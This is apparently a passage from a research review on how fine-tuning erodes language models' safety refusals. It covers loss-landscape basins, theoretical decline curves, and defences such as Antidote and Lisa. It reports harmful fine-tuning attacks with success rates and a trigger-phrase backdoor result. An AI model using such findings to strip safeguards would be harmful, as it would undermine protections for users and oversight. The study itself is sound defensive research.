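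The sides of a basin can also turn out to slope when more closely spaced noise levels are tested. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score was 0.88 without noise. It fell to 0.80 when the noise on each weight had a standard deviation of 0.003, to 0.45 at 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. The increase in noise between 10% and 90% of this loss was about half the noise needed to cause 50% of it, so the decline was between graded and steep.

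### A score for the basin

To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of (S_max − S(α)), over points where S(α) < S_max

S_max is an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, and α takes values spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 along three random directions. The score is the average safety margin, so higher is better. It leaves out points where every attack succeeds, so it measures the depth of the basin more than its width. A basin where every attack fails inside and succeeds outside would score 100 however narrow it was. Llama-2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3, so some points must have had ASRs between 0% and 100%. These could lie on the sides of the basin, or outside it where a few answers still contained a refusal phrase.

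Llama-3 ranked first on VISAGE, followed by Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna. Before the weights were changed, all four models had attack success rates between 0.2% and 2.5% on the full AdvBench list, so an ordinary safety test barely distinguishes them. Peng and colleagues propose that the VISAGE score predicts how well a model will withstand fine-tuning, and they tested this on two of the models.

| Harmful examples | ASR, Llama-2 (VISAGE 85.3) | ASR, Vicuna (VISAGE 73.3) |
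|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher VISAGE score did better each time, but after fine-tuning the gap was at most four percentage points, and both models lost nearly all their refusals. With only two models, a score unrelated to fine-tuning would have had an even chance of ranking them correctly. The score also depends on more than the weights, since removing the default system prompt from an earlier version of Mistral cut it from 74.1 to 20.8.

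### The direction that training takes

Harmful fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random, so Peng and colleagues also looked along its path. The simplest way is to interpolate between the original weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ′:

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ′

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples and, separately, on the same examples mixed with 100 safe ones. They then mapped the attack success rate (ASR) over the plane in weight space that contains the original model and the two fine-tuned ones. Each epoch of purely harmful training moved the model further from its starting point, and it ended outside the basin, the region around the original model where the ASR stays low. The model trained on the mixture stayed inside, with an ASR of 0.2%.

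The map explains where the two models ended up but gives little evidence of how suddenly the first one failed. Peng and colleagues saved only one checkpoint per epoch. They followed the training settings of Qi and colleagues, whose batches of ten would put the first checkpoint after ten gradient steps. In the six-step run, Llama-2 lost most of its refusals in fewer steps than that. Peng and colleagues also projected the checkpoints onto the line between the original and final weights, and a checkpoint off this line can have a different ASR from the point that represents it.

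Random directions are a poor substitute for this path because a model has so many weights. In a space with n dimensions, the average absolute cosine between two random directions is √(2/(πn)). For seven billion weights this is about 0.00001, so a random move hardly tests any particular direction.

Chen and colleagues report how far the weights of Qwen2.5-7B move, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights.

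| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 0.003 per weight, their estimate of the basin's size | 251 |
| The developer's own long-context version | 152 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 0.071 |

The long-context version is over 2,000 times as far from the original as the model trained on harmful examples. Yet when Chen and colleagues moved the weights towards the long-context version, safety followed much the same curve as it did in a random direction. When they moved the weights in the direction of a ten-step harmful fine-tuning run, safety collapsed quickly while maths, coding and general knowledge held up. They also searched for the most damaging direction, but every score was already at its worst at the shortest distance they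 tried, so this test cannot distinguish a sudden fall from a gradual one.

The harmful run moved the weights a distance of 0.071, all along one direction. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight moves them a total distance of 251, but typically only about 0.003 along any one direction. The harmful run therefore went more than twenty times as far in the harmful direction as the noise typically does. This is how a model can withstand a large random change and still fail after a much smaller trained one.

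In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the alignment direction, which runs from the base model to the safety-trained one, with the harmful direction, in which harmful fine-tuning moves the weights. For each direction, they measured the largest α at which the model still met a chosen standard of safety.

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.129 | 0.0099 | 13 |
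| Qwen-2-7B | 0.659 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.307 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They describe the safe region as a basin that is long in one direction and narrow in the other. Each number in the table is how far the weights had moved when a model crossed a single threshold, so the table doesn't show how abruptly safety declines around that point.

Yang and colleagues also report that the harmful and alignment directions are almost perpendicular. This is weak evidence that the two directions are special, since almost any two directions in so large a space are nearly perpendicular. Their training experiment, in which they fine-tuned Llama-2 on data that was 10% harmful, is more convincing. Penalising any movement away from the alignment direction cut the share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0%, whereas penalising movement along that direction did not reduce it.

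*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar contrast between chosen and random changes by deleting weights. Removing about 3% of a model's weights broke its safety when they were the weights that mattered most for refusing, but not when they were picked at random. Setting a random 3% of the weights to zero moves a model by about √0.03, or 17%, of the total size of its weights. That is far compared with fine-tuning, but Llama-2 was still refusing at 25% in one of the directions that Peng and colleagues tried. The pruning result is therefore further evidence that direction matters more than distance. The study compares a model before and after deletion, so it doesn't show whether safety fails gradually in between.

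### A guarantee from the width of the basin

Chen and colleagues turned the width of the basin into a lower bound on safety after any fine-tuning. The bound applies to a smoothed score, which is the share of safe answers averaged over many noisy copies of the model. If the noise has standard deviation σ and fine-tuning moves the weights a distance D, then

p_after ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_before) − D/σ )

where p is the smoothed score and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The noisy copies form a cloud around the model. If fine-tuning moves the centre of the cloud by much less than σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so their average scores cannot differ much. This holds in every direction, including the most damaging one.

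For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and a smoothed score of at least 90% before fine-tuning. The bound then guarantees a smoothed score of at least 61% after the weights move 0.003, but only 2% after they move 0.01. At 0.071, the distance they moved in the harmful run, it guarantees practically nothing. One appendix gives σ as 0.03, which would raise the guarantee at that distance to 14%. With either value, the bound is too weak to guarantee that a model stays safe after even a short harmful run.

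The smoothed score cannot drop in a true step, because a companion result limits how fast it can change to 1/(√(2π)·σ) per unit of distance, or about 133 when σ is 0.003. Falling from 90% to zero would therefore take a distance of at least 0.0068. That is a tenth of the distance covered by the harmful run, so nearly all the loss could still happen in a small part of the training. The limit also doesn't apply to the single, noiseless model that people use, whose score can change faster.

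### From distance to training time

If a basin has a steep edge, how suddenly training crosses it depends on how wide the edge is in the direction that training moves the weights and on how far each gradient step moves them. Experiments that move the weights in random directions don't measure either of these.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), treats the basin's sharp edge as established. They argue that a single large update can push a model out of the basin, while many small ones might leave it inside. The changes they measured look less abrupt. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 benign examples from Dolly, chosen in three ways according to the size of the gradient each example produced in the original model.

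| Examples used | VISAGE, Qwen2.5-7B | ASR, Qwen2.5-7B | VISAGE, Llama-3.1-8B | ASR, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Closest to the median gradient | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

These ASRs rise by moderate amounts as VISAGE falls. If safety failed abruptly at the same distance for all requests, most of them should be close to either the original value or 100%. Safety may still fail abruptly for individual requests at different distances, which an average would smooth out.

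Bach and colleagues also tried clipping, which caps the size of the gradients. Over a sequence of four ordinary training tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's average ASR was 36.7% without clipping and 31.2% with it. This small difference suggests that a few oversized updates were not the main cause of the damage. The test isn't decisive, though, because AdamW rescales gradients before applying them, so clipping may not shorten the steps much.

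The experiments that showed the narrow basin also produced intermediate levels of safety. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on sets of 1,000 examples without any penalty, the share of unsafe answers was 2.4% with no harmful examples, 16.4% when 5% of the examples were harmful, 17.6% at 10%, 24.4% at 15% and 46.8% at 20%. The model tolerated little movement in the harmful direction, but it didn't lose all its safety at a single proportion of harmful examples.

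*HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) mapped the basin again after two kinds of harmful training. Supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers shrank it, and reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers almost eliminated it. On Llama-3-8B, the ASR on HEx-PHI prompts was 79% after supervised fine-tuning and 95% after reinforcement learning. Yet the KL divergence from the original model on harmful prompts was 0.18 after supervised fine-tuning and only 0.03 after reinforcement learning. The more harmful model's token probabilities had changed less on average, so the size of the change in a model's outputs, like the size of the change in its weights, is an unreliable guide to how much safety it has lost.

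The maps with shrunken safe regions are harder to interpret. A map centred on a model that already complies with most harmful requests will show little safe territory, however the model got there. Liu and colleagues compared maps from before and after training, so their results can't establish whether the basin shrank gradually or the model crossed a fixed edge.

An abrupt loss of safety as the weights move therefore doesn't imply an abrupt loss during training. In the six-step run, Llama-2 lost its safety over several updates, at least on average across requests. To test whether the model stops refusing individual requests abruptly, an experimenter could interpolate finely between neighbouring checkpoints of a similar run and record both the probability of refusal and the answer at each point. If the probability changed smoothly while the answer flipped, the abrupt change would come from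 how the model chooses its tokens. If the probability fell steeply over a small part of the distance, the abrupt change would be a property of the weights.

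## Mathematical models of how safety declines

Token probabilities change continuously with a model's weights, but that doesn't settle how steeply they change during training. Several groups have tried to derive the shape of the decline from how training works. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, start from the probability of a safe answer. They define an alignment score

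S = average over requests x of Σ p(y | x)

where the sum runs over all the safe answers y. S is the chance that a sampled answer is safe. If the model samples at temperature 1 and the judge makes no errors, S is one minus the attack success rate (ASR).

Fine-tuning changes S by changing next-token probabilities. To first order,

ΔS = average over requests of Σₗ Σₕ p(h) · Σᵢ q(i | h) · Δp(i | h)

Here l is a position in the answer, and h is a possible text of the answer up to that position, which the model writes with probability p(h). Δp(i | h) is the change in the probability that token i comes next, and q(i | h) is the probability that the finished answer will be safe if token i comes next. Suppose answers that open with "I" are safe 99% of the time and answers that open with "Sure" are safe 10% of the time. Moving ten percentage points of probability from "I" to "Sure" then lowers S by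 0.1 × 0.89, or 8.9 points. Moving the same amount between two words that lead to safe answers equally often leaves S unchanged.

Huang and colleagues link this formula to shallow safety alignment by noting that p(h) shrinks as h gets longer. This is true of any single text, but the number of possible texts also grows, and their probabilities at each position still add up to one. Young has a better explanation, which is that q hardly differs between later tokens once the first few have settled whether the answer will be safe.

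### Why the decline is S-shaped

The simplest case is an answer of one token. Let zᵢ be the model's score for token i and pᵢ its probability. If the scores change slightly, then

Δpᵢ = pᵢ · (Δzᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼΔzⱼ)

Let m₊ be the average score change of the safe tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and m₋ the same for the unsafe tokens. The average over all tokens is S·m₊ + (1 − S)·m₋. Adding up Δpᵢ over the safe tokens gives

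ΔS = S·m₊ − S·[S·m₊ + (1 − S)·m₋] = S(1 − S)·(m₊ − m₋)

The factor S(1 − S) is the probability of a safe answer times the probability of an unsafe one. It is 0.25 when S is 50% and 0.0099 when S is 99%, so the same change in scores moves S about 25 times as far at 50% as at 99%. In longer answers, the factor appears at every position, with S replaced by the probability of a safe answer given the text so far.

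If harmful training pushes the scores of safe and unsafe tokens apart at a constant rate c, then

dS/dt = −c · S(1 − S)

Dividing both sides by S(1 − S) shows that the log-odds of a safe answer fall at the constant rate c. The solution is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − S₀)/S₀) · e^(ct))

where S₀ is the starting value. This is an S-shaped curve that falls slowly at first, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near zero. Changing c only stretches or shrinks the time axis, so the width of the transition relative to its midpoint depends on S₀ alone. The times below are in units of 1/c.

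| Harmful answers at the start | 10% of the loss | 50% of the loss | 90% of the loss | Width divided by midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 1.01 |
| 0.1% | 4.7 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 0.63 |
| 0.001% | 9.3 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 0.38 |
| 0.000001% | 16.2 | 18.4 | 20.6 | 0.24 |

If a model starts with a 1.5% rate of harmful answers, as Llama-2 did in the six-step run, its loss of safety is just wide enough to count as graded. A lower starting rate lengthens the plateau but hardly changes how long the fall takes, so a safer model seems to fail more suddenly. The width would be under a quarter of the midpoint only if the model started with fewer than about one harmful answer in 40 million. These figures describe a single request, and averaging over requests with different starting rates would usually widen the transition.

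### Driving and rebound forces

In real training the push is not constant. A step of supervised fine-tuning raises the scores of tokens that are more common in the training data than in the model's own output, and lowers the others. In the simplest version,

Δzᵢ = η · (dᵢ − pᵢ)

where η is the learning rate and dᵢ is the share of training examples that have token i. This version assumes an identity kernel. The kernel describes how a training step on one token in one context changes the scores of other tokens and in other contexts, and with an identity kernel each token affects only its own score. Substituting this into the formula for ΔS gives

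ΔS = η · S(1 − S) · [ Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)dᵢ − S·Σaᵢ² + (1 − S)·Σbᵢ² ]

where aᵢ is the probability of token i given that the model answers safely, and bᵢ its probability given that the model answers unsafely.

Huang and colleagues call the first term in the brackets the driving force. It compares the training data with the model's own safe and unsafe answers, and is negative when the data look more like the unsafe ones. The other two terms form the rebound force, which depends only on the model. This force pushes S down when S is close to 1 and up when S is close to 0.

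If there is only one safe token and one unsafe token, and all the training data are harmful, the driving force is −1 and the rebound force is 1 − 2S. Their sum is −2S, so the push weakens as the model begins to comply, as in the earlier case of two possible openings. If η is chosen to match Llama-2's ASR of 22.4% after two steps, this version gives an ASR of 63% after four steps and 80% after six, while a constant push gives 85% and 99%. The measured values, 76.4% and 87.9%, lie between the two sets of predictions.

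The formula also suggests why narrow safety data might make a model lose safety faster. The sum Σaᵢ² is 1 if the model has a single way of refusing and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely ways. If S is 95% and the unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten tokens, the rebound force is −0.945 with one refusal and −0.09 with ten. A training step lowers each token's score in proportion to its probability, so the score of one dominant refusal falls far more than that of any of ten rarer ones. Llama-2's refusals, nearly all of which began with one of two phrases, would be close to the single-refusal case.

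The "rebound" force in this formula comes from the model's current probabilities. The formula has no term for pretraining, although the name suggests a pull back towards the pretrained model. Any training data also exert a driving force, so the rebound force never acts alone. If the data matched the model's own output exactly, the two forces would cancel and S would not change.

### Testing the forces

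Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about narrow data on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They first trained the base models briefly on Alpaca so that they could follow instructions. They then taught copies to refuse HEx-PHI requests using one of four sets of refusals: one fixed sentence, ten fixed sentences, refusals written by Qwen3-8B, or those refusals rewritten in ten styles. Finally, they fine-tuned each copy on harmful answers and, separately, on Alpaca, which they expected to exert little driving force.

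Models trained on narrower refusals lost safety faster from the same level of safety, on both kinds of data. This fits the prediction, but the four sets differ in more than diversity. For example, the fixed sentence is short and gives no reasons. The experiments also used HEx-PHI requests for both safety training and testing, so the result may not hold for requests outside the safety training. The forces are too complex to measure in a large model, and Huang and colleagues describe their results as "consistency evidence".

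Their theory also assumes small steps, supervised fine-tuning, and a kernel whose relative structure stays roughly stable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the similarities between examples, which the kernel measures, stay relatively stable during training. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) finds that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning, although its directions remain stable. It proves that the initial kernel can still describe training, but on a rescaled time axis. That may be enough to predict which states the model passes through, but not the shape of the curve over gradient steps. For example, if the kernel grew tenfold halfway through, the second half of the curve would become much steeper.

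Reinforcement learning could produce a different shape, because the model learns only from answers that it generates itself. With two possible answers and a reward for the harmful one, the push is proportional to S(1 − S), so

dS/dt = −2η · [S(1 − S)]²

From a start of 1.5%, the width would be about a third of the time to the midpoint, whereas under a constant push the two would be about equal. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) simulated a similar problem with five choices, in which training stayed near a poor choice for about eight million steps. Reinforcement learning methods that rescale the rewards within each batch would shorten such a plateau.

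### The quartic law

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues try to explain why even benign fine-tuning damages safety. If only a few directions in the weights matter for safety, an update for an unrelated task should be nearly perpendicular to them, and so should barely affect safety.

They measure damage D as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal safe answers. To find how D depends on the weights, they use the Fisher matrix,

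F = average of ∇log p(y | x) · ∇log p(y | x)ᵀ

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights and the average runs over safety-related requests x and the model's answers y. If the safety-trained model already gives ideal answers, a small change Δθ in its weights causes damage of about

D ≈ ½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ

Each eigenvector of F is a direction in the weights, and its eigenvalue sets how fast damage grows along it. Moving a distance of 0.1 along a direction with eigenvalue 100 causes damage of 0.5, while the same distance along one with eigenvalue 0.01 causes 0.00005. The sensitive subspace consists of all combinations of the few eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

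The derivation first follows the weights into this subspace. If training moves them continuously against the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss, then after a short time t

θ(t) − θ* = −t·g + (t²/2)·Hg + smaller terms

Here θ* is the starting point, and g and H are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss at θ*. If g has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, the first term causes almost no drift into it. But the gradient changes direction as the weights move, and the second term describes this change. Let γ be the size of the part of Hg inside the subspace, weighted by the square root of F. With the same weighting, the drift is then about γt²/2.

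Damage is half the square of this drift, so

D ≥ ½ · (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 16 (2⁴), and training ten times as long multiplies it by 10,000. Springer and colleagues conclude that failures that seem sudden are "actually a smooth quartic".

The law requires three conditions, together called the Alignment Instability Condition. Safety must be sensitive mainly to weight changes in a few directions, the first updates must be nearly perpendicular to those directions, and the gradient must then turn so that later updates move the weights along them.

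Harmful data don't meet the second condition, because their gradient points partly into the sensitive subspace from the start. The drift therefore grows in proportion to t and the damage in proportion to t², so doubling the training time quadruples the damage. Harmful data do more damage than benign data at first, despite the lower power of t. With equal constants, the damage at t = 0.1 would be 0.01 for harmful data and 0.0001 for benign data.

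In these formulas, t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, not the number of steps. During a linear warm-up, t grows roughly as the square of the number of steps, so damage proportional to t² would grow roughly as the fourth power of the number of steps, and damage that follows the quartic law would grow roughly as the eighth.

### A gap in the proof

The formula for D is an approximation whose error can be as large as a constant times the cube of the distance moved. That distance is proportional to t at first, so the error can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at the very start, although Springer and colleagues state it for all times from zero up to some limit. For larger t, the expansion of θ(t) may no longer be accurate.

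An invented example with two weights, a and b, shows that the quartic law can fail even when its conditions hold. Both weights start at zero. The model's output has a normal distribution with mean b − a² and variance 1, and its ideal mean is zero, so the damage is ½(b − a²)². At the start, the damage is sensitive only to b. The fine-tuning loss is −a − 2ab, so training first moves only a and then starts to move b too. As the theory predicts, b grows as t², and under the quartic law the damage should be at least t⁴/2. But a² also grows as t² and almost cancels b, so the damage is only about t⁸/2. At t = 0.1, it is about 0.000000005 instead of 0.00005.

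Such a close cancellation would be a coincidence in a real model. Fourth-power growth is still plausible as the typical early behaviour, but the three conditions don't guarantee it.

The theory also requires the weights to move into the sensitive subspace faster than that subspace turns during training. It assumes that the model starts with ideal safe answers, which can be relaxed, but only if the approximation for D is still a lower bound.

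### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues checked that sensitivity is concentrated and that a score based on the Fisher matrix predicts harm, but they did not measure whether damage grows as the fourth power of time.

For the first check, they estimated the matrix from gradients on 100 safe answers, and its eigenvalues fell off sharply. Some concentration was certain, because a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 eigenvalues above zero. In a more informative comparison by Guo and colleagues, across the parts of a baseline model, the largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the total of the top 64 for refusals but only 27% for answers to science questions. Sensitivity was therefore more concentrated for safety than for answering science questions, perhaps partly because refusals share so much of their wording.

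Guo and colleagues also found that the Fisher matrix changes a great deal. Safety training reduced its largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then raised the largest eigenvalue in one part of the last layer 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They think this increase makes refusals fragile, but it could also be a result of the model losing them. They computed the gradients from fixed refusals, and such gradients are smaller the better the model predicts those refusals. Either way, a matrix measured before fine-tuning may soon be out of date.

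For the second check, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and computed an overlap score for each result,

overlap = vᵀFv

where v is the total change in the weights, compressed by a random projection. A judge rated the models' answers to AdvBench requests from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings for Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 1.11 before fine-tuning.

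| Fine-tuning data | Harm score, LoRA | Harm score, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random maths problems | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their gradients | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 4.89 | 4.51 |

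Under full fine-tuning, the overlap score was generally higher for the datasets that did more harm, except for the chosen Alpaca examples, whose overlap did not clearly stand out from that of the benign data. Under LoRA, the score did not reliably predict harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original Fisher matrix does not capture, or that how much the gradient turns matters more under LoRA. Measuring that turn takes too much compute for models of this size, so they could not check the second idea, and the condition that produces the fourth power remains untested.

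They also write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but under LoRA the dialogue summaries and maths problems barely changed Llama's score. This is evidence that benign fine-tuning doesn't always damage safety.

The overlap score compares a model before and after training, so it doesn't measure how the model changes in between. An experimenter could test the quartic law by measuring D at closely spaced early checkpoints and plotting log D against log t. The slope should be about 4 for benign data and 2 for harmful data.

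### Elasticity

An older account attributes the loss to the sheer size of the pretraining data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat a language model as a way of compressing text, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. They consider a model fitted to a huge pretraining dataset D₁, a smaller safety dataset D₂ and a still smaller new dataset D₃. As D₃ grows, the model fits the other two less well, and

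(rate of decline on D₂) / (rate of decline on D₁) ∝ |D₁| / |D₂|

where |D| is the size of a dataset. If D₁ is a million times as large as D₂, the fit to the safety data declines on the order of a million times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the weaker spring stretches further. They call this tendency to return to pretrained behaviour elasticity.

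The theorem assumes that the datasets are independent, that the probabilities of answers in each follow the same heavy-tailed distribution, and that the model is fitted to all the data together. It leaves out gradient steps, the learning rate and the order of training, although in practice a model is trained on the harmful examples last. When D₃ is very small, the rates are roughly constant, so the fit to the safety data should at first decline linearly as examples are added.

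Ji and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Safety fell quickly and then levelled off. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but fell faster and ended up less safe. The early fall was also faster in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

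A model that starts with a higher score can fall faster even if both models lose the same fraction of their distance to a floor. If two models with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 each lose half their distance to a floor of 0.3, the first loses 0.3 and the second only 0.2. However, the first model would still not end up lower than the second, so the finding that the model with the higher starting score ends up lower is better evidence for elasticity than its faster fall.

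Ji and colleagues also compared training forwards and backwards. They saved checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones (forwards) and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes very small. They conclude that going back is easier. But the two directions used different answers, and answers from an earlier checkpoint might be easier to predict.

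Bach and colleagues apply the idea to individual training examples. They argue that examples with large gradients, which conflict most with the safety-trained model's predictions, do most to trigger the return to pretrained behaviour.

However, harmful fine-tuning can leave a model refusing less often than some pretrained models do, so a return to pretraining can't fully explain the decline. The training data must also push the model towards compliance, as the driving force does.

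Huang and colleagues also found that harmful fine-tuning can return a model's behaviour to its starting point without fully reversing the change in the probabilities it assigns to safe answers. They gave Gemma-2-2B safety training, then harmful fine-tuning until it was only as safe as it had been before the safety training. In one set of runs, its average log-probability per token on the safe answers started at −1.38. After the harmful fine-tuning, it was −1.15 if the safety training had lasted 128 steps and −1.04 if it had lasted 1,024. These higher probabilities may be why such models relearn safety faster.

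### Comparing the predicted shapes

These accounts use different measures, but the first two can share an axis. (A theory by Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, gives limits on how far safety and capability can coexist rather than a path over time.) For a model with two possible answers, suppose fine-tuning has shifted the log-odds of complying by s. While s is small, the damage as Springer and colleagues define it is

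D ≈ ½ · S₀(1 − S₀) · s²

Under a constant push, s is proportional to t, so D is proportional to t². The S-shaped curve and the square law for harmful data therefore describe the same process on different axes. The quartic law corresponds to a shift that grows as t². If both patterns continued beyond the early period the theory covers, the rise in ASR would have these widths, again divided by the time to the midpoint.

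| Shift in the log-odds | Kind of data | Width, starting at 1.5% | Width, starting at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to t | Harmful | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| Proportional to t² | Benign | 0.52 | 0.32 |

With benign data, the plateau is longer and the fall is sharper relative to the plateau's length, but in all of these cases the width of the fall is at least a quarter of its midpoint. Elasticity predicts no plateau, and the measurements of Ji and colleagues show none. But their smallest dose was 100 unsafe examples, and an S-shaped curve could already have passed its slow start by then.

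The measured curves for benign data only partly fit the quartic law. Wang and colleagues found that safety declined slowly and then quickly, roughly as the law describes, but the early losses of safety from fine-tuning on dialogue summaries and database queries don't fit it. Neither result refutes the law, because it doesn't specify how long the slow early period lasts.

Some researchers expect a real jump. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes phase transitions in alignment fine-tuning as an established phenomenon. It cites Arnold and Lörch (2025), who found that behaviour changes well after the gradient peaks, so the peak could serve as an early warning. But a similar delay occurs in the smooth model with one safe and one unsafe token. In that model, the gradient is largest at the first step, while S falls fastest later, when it reaches two-thirds.

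## Experiments that slow the loss or restore refusals

Defences against harmful fine-tuning also provide evidence about how refusals disappear. If a small change to the training data preserves only some refusals, they can't all depend on a single on/off mechanism. If a few examples restore lost refusals, the fine-tuning probably left much of the earlier safety training in place.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for five epochs on 100 harmful examples mixed with varying numbers of refusals. The last column converts their attack success rates (ASRs) to log-odds.

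| Refusal examples added | ASR | Average harm score (1–5) | Log-odds of ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% | 4.82 | 2.42 |
| 10 | 72.1% | 4.03 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 26.4% | 2.11 | −1.03 |
| 100 | 23.0% | 2.00 | −1.21 |

The same 100 harmful examples can therefore leave a model almost fully compliant, mostly compliant or mostly safe, depending on how many refusals are added to them. Each of the first ten refusals lowered the log-odds of compliance about three times as much as each of the next forty, and about forty times as much as each of the last fifty. Compliance fell gradually as refusals were added, with diminishing returns, although the model may still have switched abruptly from complying to refusing on individual requests.

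The refusals also had a larger effect than their share of the data would predict. A model that copied the proportions in its training data would comply with 67% of harmful requests after 100 harmful examples and 50 refusals, but the measured rate was 26.4%. One likely reason is that the model already refused harmful requests before fine-tuning, so the refusals only had to preserve its behavior, while the harmful examples had to change it. The refusals may also have resembled the test requests more closely than the harmful examples did.

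Even 100 refusals didn't bring the attack success rate (ASR) back to its original 1.8%. With Alpaca as the fine-tuning data, 250 refusals cut the ASR from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 did no better (22.1%). Qi and colleagues think the ASR stayed above its original level because the original safety training used reinforcement learning, which training the model to imitate a few refusals may not replace.

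Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data protects a model only if the data has no cue for when to refuse and when to comply. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 harmful requests containing a trigger phrase and 100 ordinary refusals, the attack success rate was 4.2% without the trigger and 63.3% with it.

### Before, during and after fine-tuning

Other defences harden the model before fine-tuning, constrain the fine-tuning itself or repair the model afterwards. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) compared all three approaches on Llama-2-7B in *Antidote*. They trained the pretrained model on 5,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 5,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest from a sentiment classification task. A moderation model judged its answers to 1,000 new harmful requests.

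During safety training, Vaccine disturbs the model's activations in a damaging direction and trains the model to refuse anyway, so that it should keep refusing when fine-tuning shifts the activations. It didn't help here. The attack success rate (ASR) was 81.5% with Vaccine, compared with 79.4% without a defence.

LDIFS constrains the fine-tuning by penalising activations that drift away from those of the safety-trained model. It reduced the ASR to 72.3%.

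Antidote, their own method, repairs the model by deleting weights. It gives each weight wⱼ the score

average over harmful examples of |wⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where Xⱼ is the input that the weight multiplies. The weights with the highest scores contribute most when the model processes harmful text, and Antidote sets them to zero. This reduced the ASR to 64.6% and the accuracy on the sentiment task from 95.2% to 93.4%.

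Fine-tuning on the sentiment task with no harmful examples already gave an ASR of 52.3%. Measured from that baseline, Antidote prevented a little over half of the rise that the harmful examples caused.

The repair also increased with the share of weights deleted. ASR was 73.6% after deleting 1% of the weights, 68.7% after deleting 5%, and 58.9% after deleting 15%. But it is doubtful that Antidote singles out harmful weights. When Huang and colleagues scored the weights on harmless text instead, the average ASR was only about one point higher (68.5% instead of 67.4%). Much of the benefit may come from deleting weights that matter for any text, which would also disrupt whatever the model had just learned.

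### A later threshold or a gentler slope?

Huang and colleagues built Antidote because earlier defences failed at high learning rates or after many epochs. Lisa, another way to constrain fine-tuning, alternates between the customer's data and safety data, and penalises large changes to the weights. The next table gives ASRs after 20 epochs on a mixture of maths problems and harmful examples, with maths accuracy in brackets.

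| Learning rate | No defence | Vaccine | Lisa | LDIFS | Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 52.8% (4%) | 46.5% (2%) | 52.3% (4%) | 53.2% (4%) | 53.5% (4%) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 70.3% (14%) | 66.0% (11%) | 55.0% (6%) | 56.1% (5%) | 61.8% (11%) |
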